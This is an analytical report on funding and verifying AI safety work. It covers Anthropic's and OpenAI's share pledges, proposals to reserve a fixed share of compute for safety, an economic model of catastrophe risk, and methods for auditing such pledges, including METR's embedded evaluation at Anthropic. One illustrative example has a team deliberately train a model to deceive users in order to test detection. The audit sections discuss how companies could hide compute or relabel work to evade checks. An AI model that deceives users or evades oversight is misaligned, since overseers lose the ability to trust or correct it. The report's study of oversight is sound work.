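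The founders won't lose control of Anthropic by giving away shares. They own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A founder keeps a say in how that share is voted by retaining 2 percent of the ordinary voting shares he or she held at the listing. This arrangement removes one reason founders often have to delay giving, since at most companies giving away shares also means giving away votes.

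EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the new fund and the earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20 percent of its shares to public benefit. On the share count from June, the total is close to that, at about 18 percent: 5 percent from the fund, 8 percent from the founders' pledge, and nearly 5 percent from the employees' pledges with the match. But nearly half of this total is the founders' part, which any of them can withdraw.

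### How the value of a promised stake moves

Anthropic's shares first traded on 19 November 2026. The table values the fund's 846.8 million shares and 80 percent of the founders' 1.69 billion shares at the prices Canelakes reported, assuming the founders sold none in the offering. The first row uses the price from Anthropic's last private funding round, about $59 a share when calculated from Sataua's figures.

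| Price used | Per share | Public Benefit Fund | Founders' 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last private round | About $59 | $50 billion | $79 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $70 billion | $112 billion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $82 billion | $131 billion |
| Close, 20 November | $88.91 | $75 billion | $120 billion |
| Close, 23 November | $87.64 | $74 billion | $118 billion |

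The fund gained $12 billion on the first day of trading and lost $7 billion on the second. The loss was 700 times the size of the Superalignment Fast Grants, but no researcher lost funding because nobody had yet received or budgeted for the money. If the fund had already promised a laboratory a fixed share of its value each year, the same fall would have cut the laboratory's income by more than 8 percent.

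These values are also higher than the fund could expect to raise in a quick sale. It holds 846.8 million shares, 86 percent as many as the 980 million Anthropic sold in its offering, which was the largest on record. Selling them all at once would require almost as much demand as that offering did. The fund could sell a few percent each year without much effect on the price, but selling the whole stake that way would take decades.

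A higher share price could increase the size of the fund's stake as well as its value. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline for adding shares is the $83 offer price, so the first increase could come at $124.50. At that price, the company would be worth about $2.25 trillion and the additional 2 percent about $45 billion. The board may decide not to add the shares, so a careful charity would leave them out of its plans.

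### Which of these promises are binding

A gift is most secure once the donor has completed it. After an employee transfers shares to an independent charity or a donor-advised fund, she no longer owns them and can't take them back if she changes her mind or the price rises sharply. The other promises leave more to the donor's discretion.

| Promise | Who holds the shares | What holds the giver to it |
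|---|---|---|
| Employee's completed gift | A charity or donor-advised fund | The gift is final |
| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | The Foundation | Charity law protects the mission, but not the amount, date or split |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | A company that Anthropic owns | Terms that Anthropic hasn't yet published |
| Founders' 80 percent | The founders | Reputation |

The Foundation's pledge is stronger than the founders' because they could decide to keep their wealth, while the Foundation's directors can't use its shares for private benefit. The directors may still spend slowly or change the $25 billion figure, and they have no duty to fund safety research in particular.

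Anthropic set up its fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns, and said it chose this over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. The shares have therefore moved from Anthropic to a company it owns. Unless the fund's unpublished terms prevent it, a future board could presumably delay or redirect the giving more easily than the directors of an independent charity could. The flexibility could be useful, for instance for investing in a company that makes safety tools, but such flexibility usually leaves recipients less certain of their funding.

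Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty doesn't require any particular amount of giving, so directors could defend a large gift and probably a small one too. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says the prospectus leaves the company "wiggle room" and warns that pressure for profits after the listing will test its commitment to humanity's benefit.

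The founders can revoke their pledge, but they made it publicly and repeated it in a document that millions of investors could read, so breaking it would be embarrassing. However, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thought the urgency of AI might make these donors quicker. Kumar Garg, who matches funders with scientific projects, said that spending charitable money well is hard and doesn't happen automatically.

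### Donors who profit from faster AI

Critics of equity-funded safety work worry that the donors do best when AI advances quickly. Taylor wrote, as a point in the plan's favour, that the Foundation's stake would be worth more the more OpenAI succeeded. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails. Anyone who has pledged Anthropic shares therefore has more to give away if that plan works.

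Holding shares in an AI developer could influence a foundation's decisions in small ways that nobody would notice. A foundation with $74 billion in one developer's shares might consider a $20 million grant to a group that wants governments to slow AI down. If the campaign succeeded and the shares fell by a tenth, the foundation would lose $7.4 billion, or 370 times the grant. Its directors might still approve the grant, but they would have to accept that its success could reduce the money for everything else they fund, including other safety work.

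Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety among other causes. Pollard reports that in 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it themselves. This is a real safeguard, but it removes only part of the conflict of interest. The nonprofit still gains if Anthropic succeeds, and a donor who cares a great deal about its causes may want the shares to rise almost as much as if the money were personal.

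The main argument for equity pledges is the size of the sums. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, and Anthropic's fund alone was worth about nine times that on 23 November. One percent of the fund would pay for 20 grants as large as Redwood Research's $36 million. No developer has given outside safety researchers anything close to that from its yearly budget, and a company that tried would have to defend the expense to its investors every year, whereas it would have to defend a stake only once. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei counts the 5 percent contribution among the costly things Anthropic has done for the public good, and at this valuation it is hard to dispute that it was costly.

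Shares in AI companies are also a good way to save for safety work, because they are likely to be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety researchers would have the most to do. If progress stalls, the shares will fall, but the need will be less urgent. A foundation with ordinary investments wouldn't have its income rise and fall with the size of the problem in this way.

The argument works only if the money arrives in time. If AI advanced very fast in 2027, the shares might rise sharply while the founders were still under their lockup and the fund had no timetable. Even after the money arrived, researchers would need months to hire people and build up experiments. For safety work, a modest sum in early 2027 could easily be worth more than a much larger one in 2030.

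A foundation can escape the conflict of interest by selling its AI shares and buying a broad mix of other investments, which would also give its grantees a steadier income. But it would give up any further growth in those shares. If Anthropic's fund had been able to sell at the last private price, it would have raised about $50 billion for shares worth $70 billion at the offer price, leaving it $20 billion less to give away.

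## Arguments and economic models for a fixed safety share

Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI Foundation may eventually pay for a lot of safety research, but their directors decide when. If a developer instead reserved a fixed share of its own budget or compute, safety researchers would receive money or compute every year, and the amount would grow with the company. Since 2023, researchers have proposed shares ranging from 5 percent to a third, but these are shares of different totals.

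### A third of research budgets

In October 2023, a week before an international AI safety summit, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, had three Turing Award winners and a Nobel laureate among its authors, according to Insurance Journal (2023). *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

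Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They argued that companies could make AI more capable by training bigger models with more computing power, but that safety problems needed dedicated research. They wanted funding for that research to be "comparable to" funding for capabilities. A one-third share is only loosely comparable, since a company that spent the rest on capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety. Bengio and colleagues didn't estimate what solving the safety problems would cost, so the one-third figure is better read as a statement of priorities than as a calculation.

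Their broad definition of qualifying work includes interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also reducing bias and defending against AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic's estimate that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety leaves out much of this work, and it measures compute rather than money. The company may therefore be closer to a third than it appears.

Scientists from China and the West made a similar demand that month at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, described in FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). In a statement reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they asked leading developers for a "minimum spending commitment" of a third of their AI research and development on safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit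 research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The demand on developers doesn't mention ethical use, so it could be stricter than the paper's, though the fraction is the same.

### Minimum shares of compute

The 2026 proposals apply to compute, and most are also meant to slow capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require frontier developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities research, so safety would get at least five-sixths of all research compute. Both minimums are illustrative. The customer minimum would let companies keep earning revenue during a slowdown, and the safety minimum would ensure that they use some of the chips freed from capabilities research to study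 the risks.

The AI Futures Project would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, which it considers low enough to be harmless even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Once auditors had found rules that produced safety progress without much capabilities progress, the government could raise the minimum to something like 25 percent. For a pilot, the group recommends 5 to 20 percent. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, or donate the compute to safety nonprofits. The group credits Anthropic's Evan Hubinger with inspiring this part of the plan.

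Dean and Larsen would instead limit capabilities research. They roughly estimate that capping it at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A cap alone would not guarantee any compute for safety research, because a company could use all the freed chips to serve customers.

The newest proposal ties the safety share to what models can do. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to give safety 25 percent of compute by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more after that. The index combines results from many tests, and ptd puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, AI is expected to beat top human experts at nearly everything at a score of about 210.

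| Call | Safety's share | Total | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third | AI research budgets | To be comparable with capabilities funding |
| International Dialogue on AI Safety | At least a third | Developers' AI research spending | Safety needs a concerted global effort |
| AI Futures Project | About 5%, later about 25% | All compute | Low enough to tolerate cheating at first, higher once the rules work |
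| ptd | 25%, then more | Compute | Safety's share of the cost of nuclear plants |

Some people who want a slowdown haven't asked for a minimum safety share. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, which are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. A law based on these headings alone would gain time for safety research without guaranteeing it any compute.

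### The comparison with nuclear plants

According to ptd, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and 25 percent is the midpoint. The score of 205 comes from comparing the cost of the Chernobyl disaster, which ptd puts at $700 billion, with that of the worst AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which it puts at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, a score of 205 is about seven doublings higher, which would raise the damage to roughly $440 billion to $880 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl figure.

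ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. If danger doubled every 10 points, the same calculation would put the deadline at about 242, long after AI had overtaken top experts. If it doubled every 3 points, the deadline would be about 191.

A more basic objection to the 25 percent is that a company building a nuclear plant has to meet safety standards, and safety's share of the budget is whatever meeting them costs, not a figure chosen in advance. If an engineer invented a cheaper cooling system that met the same standard, safety's share would fall and the plant would be just as safe. Nobody can yet write equivalent requirements for an AI much smarter than people, so a developer can't use the nuclear percentage to work out how much research it needs.

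Most of a plant's capital cost also goes to equipment for that plant. The closest equivalent in AI is safeguards rather than research on aligning future models, so a commitment based on this comparison would need to specify whether safeguards such as OpenAI's monitoring count toward it.

The comparison does show that an industry can spend a large part of its costs on safety and still operate. ptd also presents the proposal as a middle ground that sets a precedent, but calls it obviously not enough. Aviation would be a better guide to how much safety to require. The AI Futures Project notes that the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This rule limits the risk and leaves manufacturers to work out how much they must spend to comply.

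### Gan's model of who gives up the compute

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 4 percent of its compute for research other than capabilities research. If all of that counts as safety research, the company needs another 21 percent to raise safety's share to a quarter. It could get this by reassigning every chip that serves its customers, or about a third of those used for capabilities research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these two sources.

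The model covers the period between AI that can do all of a company's coding and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, that period lasts 18 months. The company gives 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

Capabilities advance with the square root of research compute, and stronger models speed up research. If the company halves its research share, progress at a given time and capability level slows to about 71 percent of full speed, and the period ends about four months late.

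Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Gan assumes that half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute, because researchers also learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

At a 20 percent share, the company learns 1.5 times as fast as at 5 percent.

The danger at any moment, or hazard, is the chance per month that people permanently lose control of AI:

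hazard = (risk from time spent at this level + risk from advancing × speed) × e^(−knowledge)

Part of the risk grows with each month a company uses dangerous models. The rest comes from training each stronger model, however long that takes. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

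A regulator then chooses the shares that make H as small as possible, within two limits. Customers must not lose more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No level of capability must arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

Taking compute for the safety share from customers does not delay new models, but customers get less service in the meantime. If the compute comes from capabilities research instead, each new level of capability arrives later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for it but leaves people exposed to existing models for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for any chips that become available when capabilities research finishes.

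The table gives Gan's results for moving one more percentage point of compute to safety, starting from a split of 50 percent for capabilities research, 15 percent for safety and 35 percent for customers. Gan measures services in index units, not dollars.

| Source of the compute | Cut in H | Services lost | Cut in H per unit of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
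| Capabilities research, if its chips can later serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capabilities research, if they can't | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

In this model, taking the percentage point from capabilities research always reduces danger more than taking it from customers, but its cost depends on how the freed chips can be used after the period ends. If customers can use them at once, the customer share jumps to 95 percent. Slowing research delays that jump, so taking compute from customers now costs less. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, there is no jump to delay, and slowing research costs less. The two options cost the same when the customer share after the period is 63.5 percent.

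Safety work reduces risk more when more of it is done early. The largest constant safety share that customers can fund is 14.8 percent of compute, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the share instead starts above a third and falls in steps to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, the probability falls to 51 percent for the same loss of services. Knowledge gained early protects people from then on, and customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and the company has fewer chips. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the declining share lowers it to 14 percent.

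### What the model's numbers depend on

The starting risk of 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. The project also guessed that a regime of outside risk assessments could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, then works out how productive safety research must be to reduce risk by that much. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore depends on a guess about a different policy and is not evidence that safety research works this well.

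The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because AI still under control can help align its successors. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant share with the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent. The assumption has a large effect on the estimated risk but almost none on the choice between serving customers and doing research.

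That choice depends more on how much compute already goes to capabilities research. If the share is above 64 percent, taking one percentage point from it causes so little delay that research is the cheaper source even when customers could use all the freed chips. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capabilities research. The conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the rest includes free users and internal use, so Anthropic's research share could be below 64 percent.

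If society will accept losing more than about 30 percent of services, slowing capabilities research as well also does less harm than taking chips only from customers, because each chip taken from customers hurts more than the last. The same happens if the returns to customer service diminish faster. Slowing capabilities helps less if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, because people spend longer with dangerous models while researchers learn little.

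Gan's model can estimate the risk and the lost service at each safety share under its assumptions, but a regulator couldn't set the share from the model alone, because someone has to decide how much lost service a lower risk is worth. If the safety compute comes entirely out of customers' compute, a constant safety share of 15 percent leaves a 58 percent risk, 31 percent leaves 41 percent, and 46 percent leaves 31 percent. At 46 percent, customers would get only 4 percent of the compute.

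### Objections to a fixed share

A fixed share measures effort rather than results, so a company could give safety a third of its compute and learn almost nothing. The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate the danger at each company and require it to stay below a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. But such estimates are judgement calls. Companies would press the assessors to find them safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Compute is easier to measure than danger. A monthly risk limit might also give companies too little reason to fund research that takes years to produce benefits, so a minimum share could be useful even with a risk limit in place.

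Companies could also relabel capabilities work as safety work. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the research they do with safety compute. A company that used that compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. This cleverly avoids arguments over each project's purpose, but it might make the research less useful. To protect its secrets, a company might keep its newest algorithms out of safety experiments, leaving researchers to study systems unlike the ones it runs. The group would allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and auditors would have to police them.

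Honest safety research can still speed up capabilities, and publication doesn't solve that problem. The AI Futures Project's plan gives 25 percent to safety and only 5 percent to capabilities research. It assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on them directly, which would double the effective amount. Dean and Larsen's cap would cover such research, but that would discourage some useful safety work, such as research on using AI to check other AI. It seems more sensible to start with a small minimum and measure what happens. Of the uncertainties Gan tested, whether safety work advances capabilities was more valuable to resolve than whether it is unusually unproductive.

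A safety program could run out of good projects or researchers before it runs out of chips. Under Gan's formula, raising safety's share from 5 to 25 percent gives it five times as much compute but only 62 percent more learning. If learning grew with the fifth root of compute, rather than the square root as he assumes, the gain would be 19 percent. His best schedule gives safety more than a third of the compute on the first day, and the model leaves out the time needed to hire people or design experiments.

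Developers could reduce this problem by raising the share gradually and lending chips they can't use to outside researchers. A company that had to use its full share immediately would have a strong incentive to run large experiments of little value. The UK AI Security Institute turned down shortlisted proposals, which suggests that some worthwhile projects lack funding, though many may need money for salaries more than chips. AI systems that do research could also relieve the shortage of people.

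The right share may change as compute grows. In Gan's example, a constant 5 percent provides eight times as many chips after 18 months, which could be more than safety researchers can use. A fixed amount, such as OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its 2023 compute, could instead become too little.

The proposals differ on whether the share should rise or fall. ptd and the AI Futures Project would raise it, while Gan's best schedules start high and then fall. Gan assumes safety research is equally productive whatever models are available to study, but Amodei thinks stronger models make it much more productive. He compares studying alignment on 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Productivity would have to rise more than threefold between automated coding and the end of the period to reverse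 Gan's advice, and nobody has measured whether it will.

A regulator could still choose a constant share without knowing how safety research works. Gan tested 13 assumptions about this. In the ten where safety research didn't speed up capabilities, the best share chosen in advance kept the risk within 0.3 percentage points of its level under the best constant share for each assumption. Changing the share over time made a much bigger difference, cutting the risk by nearly 7 percentage points in the main example. A developer would therefore do better to promise a schedule tied to capability milestones, with dates for revising it, than a single percentage for every year.

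## How a resource pledge could be audited and enforced

Someone outside the company has to be able to measure what a developer delivers, whether it promises a fixed share or a schedule. Dean and Larsen published the most detailed method for this in November 2026. They designed it to verify a slowdown in AI development, but most of it would also work for a pledge of compute. They published it quickly and write that they aren't very confident in any given detail.

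### One job through the four steps

Halden, the invented developer that owes its alignment team the use of 10,000 chips, illustrates the method. Suppose those chips are Nvidia H100s, and Halden has since added newer chips that each do the work of 2.5 H100s. In March 2027 a researcher on the alignment team trains a model to deceive its users, to test whether the team's detection methods catch it. The job uses 1,000 of the newer chips for five days.

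The first step is to log every job the company runs. Dean and Larsen want the log to record different details for different kinds of work. The entry for a research job like this one would look roughly as follows.

| Field | Halden's entry |
|---|---|
| Type of work | Research and development |
| Owner | A named researcher on the alignment team |
| Chips | 1,000 of the newer type |
| Time | Five days in March 2027, or 120,000 GPU-hours |
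| Code and data | The training program and the conversations used for training |
| Links | The AI agent that started the job, and two test runs that the job started |

The links matter because AI agents now start many research jobs, and an auditor needs to trace each job to a person or project. When a customer uses a model, the company would instead log the customer's account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of that text later goes into training.

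In the second step, Halden converts all its chip time to a common unit and sorts the jobs. It counts each hour on its newer chips as 2.5 H100-hours, which puts the deception experiment at 300,000 H100-hours. Halden owes its alignment team 3.36 million H100-hours every two weeks, and this job delivers about 9 percent of that. If Halden counted each hour on the newer chips as 3 H100-hours, the same job would come to 360,000. Dean and Larsen would therefore require companies to publish their conversion ratios.

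People and AI classifiers would share the work of sorting jobs, mainly by whether each job improves capabilities at all. If the detection method also made Halden's chatbot more accurate, the experiment would count as capabilities research. It would still count towards Halden's pledge, which is defined by team rather than by type of work. Halden's log therefore needs another field to record whether a job counts towards the pledge. Staff should fill it in when the job starts, because by the end of the year the company will know how far short of the pledge it is and may be tempted to relabel jobs.

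The third step is to publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The company would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be selected.

Suppose all Halden's research outside capabilities used 4 million H100-hours that fortnight. The deception experiment used 7.5 percent of this, so it has about a 90 percent chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws. If Halden had mislabelled 300,000 hours of product work as safety, the chance of drawing some of it would also be about 90 percent, even if the company had split it into hundreds of small jobs. But the company writes the descriptions, and readers may not recognise product work in a short summary.

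In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the published figures. Lifland divides this into two tasks: checking that the compute the auditor can see follows the claimed split, and that there is no other compute. For the first task, Halden's auditor could read the experiment's code and ask the researcher what it was for. For the second, the auditor could compare the log with an inventory. Halden's 60,000 running H100s supply 20.16 million hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for only 18 million, including idle time, Halden has to explain the other 2.16 million.

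### Errors and pressure to cheat

Dean and Larsen think this basic version would fail in a real slowdown, when a company could gain a lead over its rivals by cheating. Among their main worries are that a company could classify capabilities research as something else or use compute outside the audit. Either could happen without a deliberate lie, since staff under a limit may drift towards whatever the rules don't count. Dean and Larsen estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure.

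Whether that 6 percent error matters for a safety pledge depends on what it is a percentage of. If the audit could be wrong about 6 percent of a company's total compute, it would reveal little about a company that devotes 4 percent of its compute to safety. If the error is 6 percent of each reported figure, the true share would be between about 3.8 and 4.2 percent, which is accurate enough for almost any pledge.

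Aggregate figures, such as the split between training and serving models, may also be too coarse for some purposes. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that checking them wouldn't be enough to catch covert AI development. It proposes that verifiers capture evidence of individual jobs in a form that nobody could later swap for something else. That is reasonable when a cheater could gain a strategic advantage, but it is probably excessive for a safety pledge, because a company that breaks one gains only some extra chips for its other work.

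A pledge of a fixed amount is easier to audit than a slowdown. To check OpenAI's 2023 pledge, an auditor would need the company's compute inventory and purchase orders as of 5 July 2023, and a record of the compute it has since used for aligning superintelligence. Suppliers should have their own copies of the orders, which would make it hard to understate the total. The auditor could ignore any compute OpenAI has bought since then, unless the qualifying work ran on it.

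Establishing how OpenAI used its compute would be the difficult part of an audit. If OpenAI didn't label computing jobs by purpose in 2023 and 2024, an auditor would have to reconstruct the record from who owned each job and from teams' quarterly budgets. The Superalignment team's budgets would be a good place to start, since the team existed for only about three quarterly reviews.

### Researchers' time, capital and staff lists

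Compute logs can't show whether a developer kept a pledge of staff or money. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for the extent and effects of automation in AI research, some of which would also be useful for checking pledges. They consider researcher headcount, the distribution of compute and the capital share of research spending relatively straightforward for companies to track. Records of how researchers spend their time would take more effort.

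An auditor could check a staff pledge against time records, because a headcount can overstate how much safety work is done. Suppose Halden promises to employ 100 safety researchers and does so, but each spends two days a week fixing faults in its chatbot. A staff list would show that Halden kept its pledge, but time records would show that it had the equivalent of only 60 full-time safety researchers. However, people often fill in time records from memory, and they may overstate their safety work if they know their managers want a high figure.

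The capital share is the fraction of research spending that goes to capital, such as compute, rather than to people. Chan and colleagues propose it for AI research as a whole, but a company could also calculate it for safety alone. If Halden spent $100 million on safety research, $90 million of it on salaries, the capital share would be 10 percent. If the capital share of Halden's other research were 70 percent, the safety team would probably be short of chips, even if Halden had kept a pledge to spend $100 million.

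To audit a staff pledge, an outsider could compare a list of names, duties and managers with the payroll, then publish only the totals. A company may let an auditor see numbers it won't publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta declined to give the Future of Life Institute the sizes of their safety teams in 2026, but Anthropic let METR review internal headcount data later that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

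Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of compute distribution and capital shares, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Such totals would be useful for following the field but not for checking a developer's pledge. If two developers used equal amounts of compute for safety, and one doubled its amount while the other cut its own to zero, the total wouldn't change.

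### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The closest thing to such an auditor in practice is the embedded evaluator. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and the company soon announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can watch models in training, speak directly to employees and verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments". A resource pledge could easily be one of those commitments. But Accenture's planned work consists of testing models and their safeguards, and checking models' alignment.

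Under the partnership, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. The amount and period are more definite than in many resource pledges, but "expect" is weaker than "will", and the companies didn't define which spending counts. Accenture could perhaps include the cost of training thousands of consultants to test customers' chatbots, if it did so. Neither company named anyone to check the spending.

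Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and in early discussions with several other organisations.

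Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, and thinks this rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate. METR meets a high standard of independence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Accenture is less clearly independent because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers.

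According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compared this to the inspectors whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank inspectors have legal authority and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

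### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's November assessment is the best test so far of how much the public can learn from such access. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, AI use and headcount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as calling its access to internal research data unprecedented.

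METR used this access to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. It concluded that the rate was probably about twice what it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was not trying to measure how much compute safety researchers received, but an evaluator who can see how much compute each kind of training uses is close to having the records needed to do so.

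The redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that they covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept private. So readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing but can't evaluate it themselves.

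The terms of redaction seem to vary. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any non-public information for the November assessment. In October, according to Сизов, Anthropic had described a narrower right for the embedded team, under which it can't veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The terms may differ because work on the November assessment began in August, before Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators.

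Even under the narrower terms, developers might object to disclosing compute. Anthropic gave compute information as an example of what it can't share publicly for commercial reasons. A pledge could allow for this by having the auditor publish only a percentage. Halden's auditor, for example, could announce that the company had delivered 96 percent of the GPU-hours it owed that year, without revealing how many chips it had or what the team did with them. The public could then see how far Halden had kept its pledge, while rivals would learn very little.

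A precise figure is better than a yes or no, as a disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report illustrates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI's boost to Anthropic's research as large but short of a doubling. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A developer that had promised 20 percent and delivered 19.7 percent could word its report just as carefully, and nobody would notice without an outside reader.

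METR has also disagreed publicly with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's willingness to contradict the company is encouraging for anyone who wants it to check a pledge.

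### Whose job it is to check a pledge

None of these evaluators appears to have been asked to check a resource pledge. They mainly assess what models can do, how well companies control them and how large the risks are. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes an assessment for which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with some non-public information. The assessment covered the models' capabilities, alignment and monitoring, but not OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which is the resource pledge that most needs checking.

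A broader kind of audit could cover resource pledges. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information. A company's claim that it is giving safety a fifth of its compute fits that definition well. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover how a company makes its safety decisions, not just the products it releases. They describe four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings.

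Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until it closed in 2024, now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. It backed an Illinois law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. The requirement will take effect six months after OpenAI's four-year compute pledge ends. Because the audits check compliance, they would probably cover a resource pledge only if the company had put it in a document it was legally required to follow.

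### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised to hire auditors sooner than that under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories and describe the commitments as voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

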